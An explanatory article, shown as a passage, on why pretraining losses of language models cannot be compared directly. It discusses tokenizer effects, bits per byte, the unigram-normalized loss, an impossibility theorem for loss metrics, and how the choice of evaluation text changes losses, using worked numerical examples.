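# Why pretraining loss cannot be compared directly across language models

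## What pretraining loss is and why people compare it

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers run the model over enormous quantities of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the pieces that actually come next get higher probabilities. Pretraining loss, which this process reduces, measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

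Developers watch the loss during a training run, researchers fit curves to it, and forecasters extend those curves to estimate how capable a larger model will be. People also compare the losses of different models directly, although these are usually not measured in the same way, and two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in ability.

### Scoring one sentence by hand

A tokenizer is a fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, each of which may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Tokenizers differ between developers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), a study done mostly at OpenAI, used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*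 (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025), a study done at Apple, used a vocabulary of about 150,000.

Take the sentence "The cat sat down." Suppose that a tokenizer cuts it into five tokens, and that a model gives each one the probability below in view of the tokens before it. (The probabilities are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
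| cat | 1/64 | 6 |
| sat | 1/8 | 3 |
| down | 1/4 | 2 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five, 1/65,536. Products like this become unmanageably small over a long text, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is 16 bits, and dividing by five tokens gives a loss of 3.2 bits per token. Most papers use the natural logarithm instead and report the loss in nats, where one bit is 0.693 nats; the same sentence then scores about 2.22 nats per token. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T the general formula is

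L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), with the sum running over every position t.

The loss is the cross-entropy between the text and the model's predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so it gives the same information on another scale. Here the perplexity is about 9.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about nine tokens.

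Now suppose a second developer's tokenizer treats "down." as one token, and this developer's model gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1/65,536. The 16 bits are now divided among four tokens, so the loss rises to 4 bits per token and the perplexity to 16, even though the two models predict the sentence equally well. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used library for testing models, warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that both the number of tokens per document and the average difficulty of predicting a token vary across tokenizers. Dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens gives bits per byte, which removes the effect of differing token counts.

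No model can bring the loss to zero. After "The cat sat", a writer might continue with "down", "on" or "still", and even a perfect predictor could only assign each word its correct probability. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the text, and cross-entropy cannot fall below it.

### Which text, and which model

A model can memorise passages it has trained on, so researchers prefer to measure the loss on text held out of training, which is called the validation loss. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens for this, and also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. Other groups report the training loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) did so in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study behind the model Chinchilla, after smoothing out the fluctuations. They argued that the corpus held more tokens than the training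 runs used, so each new batch was a fair test. "The loss" in a technical report may therefore be either the validation loss or the training loss.

With both procedures, the text tends to resemble the developer's own training data, which differs from one developer to another. The data mixture is the proportion in which a developer samples each kind of source. Chinchilla's was 45% from a large web collection, 30% books, 10% from a second web collection, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. Krajewski and colleagues used 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, with no separate share for books. Averaging a model's predictions over text that is nearly a third books is a different test from averaging them over text that is a quarter code and mathematics.

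Pretraining loss also describes a model at only one stage of its training. Pretraining produces a base model, which is designed to do little besides continue text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers; *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) labels these later versions "instruct" and "think". The public mostly uses the later versions, which pretraining loss describes only indirectly.

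Downstream scores, which are a model's results on benchmark tasks such as school mathematics problems, small programming exercises or multiple-choice science questions, are closer than loss to what users care about. Some of these scores are computed from the same probabilities as the loss. In one common way of marking multiple-choice questions, which Biderman and colleagues set out formally, the evaluator computes the log-probability of each answer and takes the highest as the model's choice. The score depends only on which answer ranks first, so if a model raises the right answer's probability enough to move it from far behind to a close second, its loss on that answer improves but its score does not change.

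### The scaling law

Interest in comparing losses grew out of a regularity. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on held-out text falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, so long as neither of the other two holds it back. In a power law each doubling of the input cuts the output by the same fraction; for parameters, a doubling multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted an equation that has since become the standard form:

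L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a limited sample for a limited number of steps. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and together they make up the reducible loss. E is the irreducible loss, which, according to the fit, no amount of scale removes. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the loss of an ideal predictor and identify it with the "entropy of natural text".

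E is an estimate for one corpus, in the units of one tokenizer, not a constant of nature as that phrase suggests. Splitting the same corpus into longer tokens raises the entropy per token, as in the cat example, and replacing the corpus with computer code changes how unpredictable the text is. The law's other constants also depend on the corpus and tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the scale constants in their own equations depend on vocabulary and tokenization and so lack "fundamental meaning".

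Even with the corpus and the tokenizer fixed, E is hard to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. The researchers expect E to become reliable only where the curve starts to flatten, so the result is weaker evidence against estimates from large models.

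The general shape of the law seems to carry over from one corpus to another. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a web corpus and on code, with the same tokenizer, and found that the best way to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and tokens hardly changed. That finding doesn't show that the height of the loss curve also carries over.

### From compute to loss to benchmark score

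Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the usual architecture, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Once a developer fixes the ratio of tokens to parameters, the scaling law predicts loss from compute alone. Researchers separately fit a second curve that predicts benchmark score from loss. They can then combine the two curves to forecast a model's benchmark score from its training compute.

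Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) publicly built and tested this chain in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models on three datasets with a single tokenizer. They then used small experiments to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 benchmark tasks, and came within one percentage point. Training that model took 20 times as much compute as all the small experiments together. They caution that individual tasks are harder to predict than the average, and that the link from loss to error holds among models trained on the same data.

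Outside forecasters also rely on the chain from compute to loss to task performance, because they can estimate a model's compute more easily than they can test a model that does not exist yet. A scaling law predicts only the loss, and Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* points out that loss does not directly predict performance on tasks. One of Epoch's forecasts, the Direct Approach, starts from the Chinchilla law and tries to estimate when language models will match humans at scientific tasks. *Now this is forecasting*, on the Alignment Forum, explains the method.

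People who want to know a model's task scores still look at its loss because loss falls smoothly where scores jump. The classic evidence is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On three tasks that required a written answer, including modified arithmetic and unscrambling words, models trained with up to 10²² FLOP got almost everything wrong. The error rate showed no progress until larger models suddenly succeeded, even though the loss on the correct answers had been falling all along.

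Much of the jump comes from counting an answer as correct only if every token is right. Suppose an answer is five tokens long. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 produces the full answer 3% of the time. At 0.7 per token it manages 17%, and at 0.9 it manages 59%. Over the same range, the loss per token falls gradually from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.11 nats. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sudden appearance of an ability may be a product of the metric, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Sparse data can add to the effect. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump, according to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024).

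Still, the score can be hard to forecast even when the loss is smooth. In the 2022 study, the loss also bent at about the point where the error rate dropped, and on three multiple-choice tasks the models came to assign higher probability to both the wrong and the right answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, regardless of the metric. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

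Some researchers doubt that loss should be used as an intermediate step in forecasting benchmark accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting loss from compute, then accuracy from loss, adds error at each stage. They fitted accuracy directly to compute, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and missed by about two percentage points on average for held-out models with up to 6.7 times the compute. Others object to the second stage, because the usual method assumes that average loss over the validation text is enough to predict performance on every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and tries to avoid it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports better forecasts from measures tailored to each task than from either loss or compute.

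These disputes concern forecasting within a single training recipe, where losses are most comparable, but even there a lower loss does not always mean a better model. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in two stages. In the first stage, benchmark scores rose as the loss fell. The developers tried three configurations for the second stage, and each had a lower final loss and worse benchmark scores than the one before. They suspect that the second-stage training text was a poor match for what the benchmarks test.

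A reported pretraining loss depends on the tokenizer, the text used to measure it, and the model itself. Two developers use different tokenizers, so their losses per token are in different units. Each also measures loss on its own corpus, and their models differ in architecture, training method and training data. Their reported losses therefore can't be compared directly.

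## Converting losses between tokenizers, and what the conversion cannot remove

A tokenizer with a large vocabulary usually cuts a text into fewer, longer tokens, and, as the cat example showed, this raises the loss per token even when the predictions are equally good. The effect is large enough to matter when comparing released models. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while Gemma 7B, a model of similar size, has 256,000. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fits a formula that estimates tokens per character from vocabulary size alone. It gives about 3.9 characters per token for a vocabulary of 32,000 and 4.4 for one of 256,000. If two models with such tokenizers gave a text the same probability, the one with the larger vocabulary would have a loss per token about 11% higher.

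### Bits per byte

The usual remedy is bits per byte (BPB), which divides the total loss in bits by the text's length in bytes, a number that no tokenizer can change. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and many other characters take two to four. Multiplying and dividing by the number of tokens gives

BPB = (tokens / bytes) × (total bits / tokens) = tokens per byte × bits per token.

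For a loss in nats, this becomes

BPB = loss in nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token).

Here are two invented models, measured on the same million bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, nats per token | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Loss, bits per token | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| BPB | 0.721 | 0.690 |
| Total loss, bits | 721,000 | 690,000 |

Model B has the lower BPB even though model A has the lower loss per token. B's loss per token is 10% higher, but its tokens are 15% longer, so B needs fewer bits for the whole text. The two models would tie in BPB if B's loss rose to 2.30 nats per token.

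A compression program can use a language model's probabilities to store text. It needs about −log₂ p bits for a piece of text to which the model gave probability p, so the total loss in the last row is roughly the size of the compressed file. For this reason, researchers also call the total loss the code length.

The idea of using a unit of the text itself is much older than these models. Claude Shannon measured the entropy of English in bits per letter in 1951. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) attributes to a 2019 blog post by Sabrina Mielke the general rule that perplexities per token are not comparable when the texts are segmented differently, but any measure is comparable if its denominator does not depend on the segmentation. The abstract of Mielke's talk *Fair comparisons for generative language models* says she began writing a post on proper comparisons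 after seeing a paper that claimed it couldn't compare itself with earlier work because the segmentation differed.

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) preferred BPB as the metric for their large public corpus, drawn from 22 sources. They chose bytes over characters because Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, is somewhat ambiguous about what counts as one character. Bits per character uses the same formula with characters in place of bytes, as *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity* (2024) explains. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad test suite, later used BPB as its main metric on the Pile.

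To make the conversion, evaluators need the average number of bytes per token, measured on the same text as the loss. Gao and colleagues reported 0.29335 tokens per byte for GPT-2's tokenizer across the Pile, or about 3.4 bytes per token, along with separate figures for each component. *How long is a piece of string?*, an empirical study of tokenizers, finds that the rate varies a good deal between models and between kinds of text, and that common rules of thumb about token length are too simple. A small error in the rate can change which model ranks higher. If model A really averaged 4.2 bytes per token, its BPB would be 0.687 and it would be ahead of B again. An outsider who knows only a developer's loss per token, measured on private text, cannot make the conversion reliably.

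BPB also does not correct for differences in context. The *Holistic Evaluation* procedure for the Pile cuts each document into non-overlapping chunks as long as the model's maximum input. The model must predict the beginning of each chunk without the preceding text, so shorter chunks tend to raise the loss. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, model A's chunks would cover about 8,200 bytes and model B's about 9,400. Some of B's advantage could come from the extra context.

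### One string, many tokenizations

A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one standard way, although its vocabulary allows others. A vocabulary with a token for "down" probably also has tokens for "own" and for each letter, so a model could write the word as "down", as "d" and "own", or letter by letter. The probability that the model writes the word is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences, but evaluators normally count only the standard one. If the model gives the standard sequence a probability of 0.250 and the alternatives a combined 0.005, the word's true probability is 0.255, but the evaluator records 0.250. Leaving out the alternatives lowers the recorded probability, so it can only overstate the loss.

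Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, measured how much perplexity falls when a text's probability is summed over its possible tokenizations instead of taken from just one. The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they estimated the sum from 128 tokenizations of each document. They trained one model on English news and another on German news. On held-out English news, summing lowered the perplexity per word only from 22.62 to 22.56. The improvement was larger on text unlike the training data, reaching 1.9% on scientific abstracts and 0.9% on a German web corpus.

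These corrections are small in units of loss. The 1.9% fall in perplexity is about 0.027 bits per word out of about 7.5, or less than 0.4% of the loss, whereas the BPB of models A and B differs by about 4%. Counting only the standard tokenization is unlikely to reverse a comparison with a gap that large, but it could reverse a close one on unfamiliar text. The true correction may be somewhat larger, because the sampled sum tends to be an underestimate. Cao and Rimell also expect tokenization to matter more in languages with richer word formation than English.

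The alternatives add so little partly because ordinary training shows a model only the standard tokenization. Cao and Rimell measured the loss on multi-token words that appeared more than once in a news article. The average loss fell from 12.15 on the first appearance to 4.11 when the word was repeated with the same split, but rose to 20.40 when the repeat was split differently, as if the word had not appeared before.

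### The score of a model that has learned nothing

Many papers describe BPB as "tokenizer-agnostic" or as independent of vocabulary size. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this claim on untrained models. An untrained model assigns a probability of about 1/V to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, so its loss is about log₂ V bits per token. In the example they work out, the random initial weights change this loss by 0.0045 bits per token. None of these models has learned anything, so a measure of the model alone should give them all the same score.

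Loss per token clearly fails this test. It equals log₂ V, which is 8 bits for a vocabulary of 256 and 20 bits for one of about a million, so the smallest vocabulary always looks best. For BPB the score is

BPB of an untrained model = tokens per byte × log₂ V.

As the vocabulary grows, the average loss per token rises and the same text is split into fewer tokens. Bits per byte (BPB) would be independent of vocabulary size only if these two effects cancelled exactly.

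To see whether they do, Schaeffer and Koyejo used byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common way to build a vocabulary. BPE starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. They built the vocabulary from 10 gigabytes of English web text and counted the tokens in about one more gigabyte, at every vocabulary size from 256 to 1,048,576.

| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | BPB, untrained |
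|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.56 | 4.50 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.00 | 5.09 | 3.93 |

Bits per byte (BPB) is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Increasing the vocabulary from there to a million raises the loss per token by 37% but the average token length by only 13%, so BPB rises, although neither model contains any information about English.

BPE builds its vocabulary from real text, so common strings such as "the" become single tokens, and even an untrained model that gives every token equal probability favours ordinary English over random bytes. A tokenizer that learns nothing from data gives no such advantage. If it cuts text into blocks of k bytes, there are 256^k possible blocks, so an untrained model's loss is 8k bits per block, or 8 bits per byte for any k. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives theoretical support by showing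 that, for certain artificial sources of text in which each symbol depends on the few before it, a suitable tokenizer lets even a model that ignores context come close to the best possible loss.

The best vocabulary size for an untrained model also varies with the text, from 504 tokens for Hindi to about 8,000 for code and 117,000 for Russian. The method of building the vocabulary matters too. SuperBPE is a variant of BPE that allows tokens to cross word boundaries. With vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, the released BPE and SuperBPE tokenizers give untrained models scores that differ by 0.88 BPB on the same English text.

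These gaps don't show how far BPB misleads about trained models, because the head start must disappear as models approach perfection. With any lossless tokenizer, meaning one whose tokens can be converted back to the original text, a perfect predictor could in principle reach the text's entropy per byte. Real models are somewhere between untrained and perfect, and the 0.7 BPB gap between the two larger vocabularies in the table is as large as some trained models' entire BPB. Other researchers had already reported that dividing by bytes was an incomplete correction. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, Paloma, a 2024 benchmark for comparing losses, reports BPB but recommends that developers use a fixed vocabulary where they can.

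### Subtracting the loss of a simpler model

Tao and colleagues took a different approach. They wanted to find the best vocabulary size for a given training budget, and they needed a loss that would not rise just because the vocabulary was larger. They adapted a measure that Roh and colleagues had proposed in 2020, the unigram-normalized loss:

L_u = −(1/T) × Σ log [ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) / u(x_t) ]

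Here T is the number of tokens, p is the model's probability for the next token, and u(x_t) is that token's overall frequency in the corpus. A unigram model ignores context and always predicts each token with probability u. L_u is the language model's loss per token minus the unigram model's loss per token. It is usually negative, and lower is better. A rare token has a high loss under both models, and the subtraction is meant to leave only what the language model has learned from context.

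Tao and colleagues trained models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, excluding vocabulary parameters, and varied the vocabulary from about 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. They concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies, and that Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000. These conclusions rely on L_u being "vocabulary-insensitive", as they describe it.

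Schaeffer and Koyejo show with a short derivation that it isn't. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so L_u is the model's total loss minus the unigram model's total loss, all divided by the number of tokens. Multiplying and dividing by the number of bytes gives, with every loss in bits,

L_u = bytes per token × (BPB of the model − BPB of the unigram model).

The factor in front, bytes per token, reintroduces the problem that BPB was meant to solve. Suppose two models give a text the same probability, so both have a BPB of 0.70, and the unigram models for their tokenizers both have a BPB of 2.20. The bracket is −1.50 in each case. If one tokenizer averages 4.0 bytes per token and the other 4.6, L_u is −6.0 for the first model and −6.9 for the second. The second model looks better because its tokens are longer. Roh and colleagues argued that their measure was independent of vocabulary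 size, but according to Schaeffer and Koyejo, Roh's proof splits one word in the vocabulary into two and the experiments remove rare words. Neither changes how a tokenizer cuts words into fragments.

Tao and colleagues had also defended L_u by showing that, across their runs, it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which on a single text is the same as BPB up to a constant factor. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published graph and labelled each with its model size. Larger models do better on both measures, so pooling models of very different sizes produces a high correlation even if the measures are unrelated among models of the same size. But L_u is meant to compare vocabularies at a given model size, and within single sizes the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted each size's average from both measures, the overall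 correlation was 0.057.

So a developer would choose a different vocabulary size depending on the measure. In those runs, L_u was lowest at vocabularies between about 10,000 and 48,000, depending on the model. For every model size, bits per character was lowest at 96,256, the largest vocabulary tried, so the real optimum may be larger.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also report a units error in the code that Tao and colleagues used to fit their law. The code divides the vocabulary size by 1,000 before estimating the number of tokens. For one training budget, the optimal vocabulary under the published law was about 35,000 tokens, and refitting the law with the true token counts lowers it to about 20,000. Many other values fit almost as well, so the refit is stronger evidence against the 35,000 figure than for the 20,000 one.

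### Three properties that no metric combines

It would be natural to look for a better formula. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that there is a limit to what any formula can do. They ask for three properties:

- Truth scores best: with the tokenizer fixed, a model that gives each text its true probability gets a better expected score than a model that makes any other predictions.
- Same predictions, same score: two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers cut the text.
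- Untrained models tie: models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

A small example shows why no metric can have all three. Suppose the only possible texts are aa, ab, ba and bb. One tokenizer has the tokens "a" and "b", and an untrained model using it gives each text a probability of 1/4. A second tokenizer also has the token "ab", so its untrained model gives the text ab a probability of 1/3 and each of the other texts 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The remaining probability goes to sequences that are not the standard tokenization of any of the four texts. Excluding those sequences and rescaling gives ab a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

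The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that real texts follow the letter tokenizer's untrained predictions, so each of the four turns up a quarter of the time.
2. Build a model that uses the letter tokenizer but copies the other tokenizer's predictions. It begins with "a" with probability 2/3, follows "a" with "b" with probability 3/4, and follows "b" with either letter with probability 1/2. This gives ab 1/2 and each of the others 1/6.
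3. If truth scores best, the untrained letter model must beat the copy, because its predictions are the true ones and the copy's are not.
4. If the same predictions get the same score, the copy must score exactly as well as the untrained model that has the "ab" token.
5. The untrained letter model therefore beats the untrained model with the "ab" token, and the two do not tie.

The letter model's code length is 2.00 bits per text, and the other model's is 2.19. If ab made up half of all texts and the other texts were equally common, the second model would have the shorter code length, at 1.79 bits. BPE has the same advantage on English text because its tokens match common strings.

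The general proof follows the same steps for any two lossless tokenizers whose untrained models make different predictions. It assumes that some model can copy any set of predictions, which a network of fixed size may not be able to do, so the theorem rules out a metric that works for all possible models. Every metric in use gives up at least one of the properties:

| Metric | Truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
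|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Yes | No | No |
| BPB | Yes | Yes | No |
| BPB minus the untrained model's BPB | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unigram-normalized loss | Yes | No | Only if the unigram model counts as untrained |

Whether BPB's failure matters depends on what one is comparing. Subtracting the untrained score measures how much training has improved a model, which is useful for evaluating a training method. But it penalises a developer for having a good tokenizer. A tokenizer that already encodes text efficiently leaves less room for training to improve the score, so two systems with identical predictions would receive different scores if one had a more efficient tokenizer.

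### From code length to a right answer

Most people who compare losses want to know which model will do better at tasks, and here BPB has another weakness. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option ranks first, whereas BPB counts every bit of the correct answer's code length. Schaeffer and Koyejo divide that code length into three terms:

−log₂ p(answer) = −log₂ p(one of the options) − log₂ p(correct option, given one of the options) − log₂ p(exact wording, given the correct option)

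They call these the format, decision and rendering terms. Suppose a model gives the four options a combined probability of 1/64, with half of that on the correct one. The format term is then 6 bits and the decision term is 1 bit. The rendering term is zero because each option has only one accepted wording. Under another tokenizer, the combined probability might be 1/16, with half still on the correct option. The answer's code length would fall from 7 bits to 5, but the model would be no better at choosing.

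The effect can again be large in untrained models. Correct answers in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option, exam-style questions, average 44.3 bytes. An untrained model's BPB on these answers is lowest at a vocabulary of about 39,000, where its loss is about 135 bits per answer, with 95.5 in the format term and 40.0 in the decision term. The decision term would be only 2 bits if the model chose evenly among the four options. It is much larger because each extra token makes an option about 39,000 times less probable, so the model puts nearly all its probability on whichever option has the fewest tokens. Increasing the vocabulary to about a million adds 27.8 bits per answer, 20.0 of them in the format term, while accuracy stays at the level of guessing.

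The result is even clearer when the model only has to give the letter of its answer. Each of the four labels is a space and a letter, which take up two bytes and become a single token once the vocabulary reaches 413. At that size, the untrained model's BPB is half of log₂ 413, or 4.34. At a vocabulary of about a million, it is half of 20, or 10.00. Accuracy is 22.95% throughout, because the four labels always tie and the scoring program then picks the first option.

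Both the decision term and the format term matter. A multiple-choice test supplies the options, but a person who asks a model an open question also needs it to reply in a suitable form, and some of what the format term measures is useful there. Separating the two terms explains how two models can differ in BPB on a benchmark's own answers and get the same score. Schaeffer and Koyejo find that the format term also accounts for most of the BPB difference between tokenizers in trained models.

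The rendering term matters when a task accepts many different answers. A correct solution to a mathematics problem can be worded in many ways, and many different programs can pass the same tests. Two models might give correct solutions the same total probability but favour different wordings. A score based only on correctness cannot distinguish these models, but a score that is best only when a model gives each exact text its true probability must do so. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can both ignore wording and be best only at the true probabilities, so no change to the formula for BPB could achieve both.

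### The case for bits per byte

BPB measures exactly how many bits a particular tokenizer and model together need to encode a particular text. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept this, and note that several of the papers they criticise use BPB for that purpose. Developers release a tokenizer and a network together, so when someone compares finished systems as predictors of text, the tokenizer's advantage is part of the system's performance. That advantage distorts the comparison when researchers want to attribute a difference in BPB to something else, such as the network's design or its training data, so they need to keep the tokenizer fixed.

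The sharpest public defence came from Tomasz Limisiewicz, whose paper *Compute Optimal Tokenization* depends on this kind of comparison. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues looked for the number of bytes per token that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo's summary, the best number is near four and falls slowly as compute grows. Tao and colleagues had recommended larger vocabularies for larger models, which generally means more bytes per token. Nobody has explained the contradiction, though the two groups measured loss in different ways.

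Limisiewicz replied to Schaeffer and Koyejo on 8 October 2026 in a thread on X, which they quote in part in their paper. He objected that they had compared models' benchmark scores with BPB on the benchmark's own questions and answers. He thinks BPB should be measured on a held-out part of the pretraining data. He argues that BPB measured this way gives a useful early indication of how well a model will perform and lets researchers compare models with different tokenizers, though he concedes that it is "not a perfect predictor".

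Schaeffer and Koyejo answer that a correlation between BPB on one kind of text and scores on another doesn't show that BPB measures the ability being tested. In the trained models they examined, the direction of the correlation depended on the text used, and for some combinations of text and task, models with higher BPB scored better. On one school mathematics benchmark, however, lower BPB on held-out pretraining text did go with higher scores, and it predicted them better than BPB on the benchmark's own text did, which partly supports Limisiewicz. A developer choosing between tokenizers can use BPB where it predicts scores without knowing why it does, but would have to check it on each task of interest.

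## How the choice of evaluation text changes the loss

Limisiewicz and his critics disagreed partly about which text to use when measuring BPB. That choice affects BPB even for one model with one tokenizer, because some text is much easier to predict than other text.

### A weighted average

A validation set usually contains several kinds of text. Its loss is the average of the losses on each kind, weighted by how much of the set each kind makes up:

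L = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + … + s_K L_K

L_i is the loss on the i-th kind of text, and s_i is that kind's share of the set, counted in bytes for BPB and in tokens for loss per token. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes validation sets in the same terms when explaining how researchers predict the effect of a training mixture.

Suppose model P has a BPB of 0.80 on web text and 0.40 on code, while model Q has 0.78 and 0.50. (All four numbers are invented.)

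| Validation set | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% code, 90% web | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| 40% code, 60% web | 0.640 | 0.668 |

Model P is the same in both rows, but its loss is 16% lower on the set with more code. The ranking also changes, with Q ahead when code makes up less than a sixth of the set and P ahead when it makes up more. Developers' mixtures differ enough to change the loss noticeably. Chinchilla's had 4% code, and Krajewski and colleagues' had 15%. If the rest were web text, P's loss would be 0.784 on the first mixture and 0.740 on the second.

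Code is usually easier to predict per byte because it is so repetitive. Variable names recur many times, the grammar of the language often determines the next symbol, and indentation fills many bytes with spaces. Contracts and other formal documents also repeat stock phrases. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models that predict one byte at a time and found that many bytes had almost no loss and that the larger losses were concentrated near the boundaries of word-like chunks. Text with long, predictable stretches therefore has a low average loss per byte.

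Difficulty varies even within one kind of text. *LLMZip* (2023) used the language model LLaMA to compress ten 100,000-token batches of text8, a standard sample of cleaned-up Wikipedia text. The loss ranged from 0.675 to 0.748 bits per character across the batches, a difference of 11%.

### Paloma's 546 domains

The most detailed public study of this variation is Paloma, which Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, assembled from 16 sources of English text and code. They divided about 124 million tokens into 546 domains, such as a single Reddit forum, a programming language or an academic field. They also set five rules for a fair comparison:

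- Remove any training document that shares a paragraph with the evaluation text.
- Keep the training documents in the same order where possible.
- Sample enough text from each domain to give a stable result.
- Use the same tokenizer for every model, or BPB where that is impossible.
- Feed the evaluation text to every model in the same format.

Under these rules they trained six models, each with a billion parameters and on about 150 billion tokens, and changed only the training corpus. Three of the corpora (C4, mC4 and RefinedWeb) were filtered crawls of the web. The other three (Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama) also included curated sources such as books, academic papers and code.

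The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it. Guessing evenly among the tokenizer's tokens would give a perplexity of only about 50,000. The second collection contains large amounts of LaTeX, the markup that scientists use to typeset papers. The researchers suspect that C4's filters had removed nearly all such text from training, so the model probably had little chance to learn the format.

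The method of averaging also matters a lot for a result like this. Magnusson and colleagues averaged perplexity over the domains in each source, and the difficult collection is one of seven in RedPajama. If the other six each had a perplexity of 15, the average would be about 56,000, whereas averaging the losses first and then converting to perplexity would give about 64.

Paloma also reports perplexity over the whole benchmark, excluding code and three sources with a lot of hate speech. The three models trained only on web crawls did worst. But Paloma samples about the same amount from each domain, and most domains do not come from web crawls, so web text has a much smaller share than in most training corpora. The paper notes that this overall figure favours models that handle a wide range of sources.

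The effect of more training varied by domain. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4 model on 43. The other models improved on almost every domain, but typically about twice as fast on their most improved domain as on their least improved. In the Pythia family, a public series of models that differ mainly in size, larger models did better on every domain, but the rate of improvement with size varied widely.

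Even within a domain, average loss can hide differences between tokens. About 5% of distinct tokens accounted for roughly half the total loss of Pythia's 7-billion-parameter model, because those tokens are so common. That model had a lower perplexity than the 1-billion-parameter version on every domain, but the smaller model predicted between 8.5% and 32.1% of distinct tokens better, depending on the source.

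The choice of evaluation text seems to matter less when the training mixture is fixed. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares models of three sizes trained on one mixture and finds that the loss on a wide range of held-out domains largely follows the same trends as the main validation loss. Developers can't rely on this when they compare their models with a competitor's, because the training mixtures differ.

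### Which text tracks benchmark scores

If different texts rank models differently, a developer needs to know which ranking to trust. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 one-billion-parameter models on 25 billion tokens from the Pile, giving each model a different mixture of 17 of the Pile's components. They measured each model's loss on the separate components and its scores on 13 benchmarks, mostly of common sense and reading comprehension. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 43.7 to 47.9.

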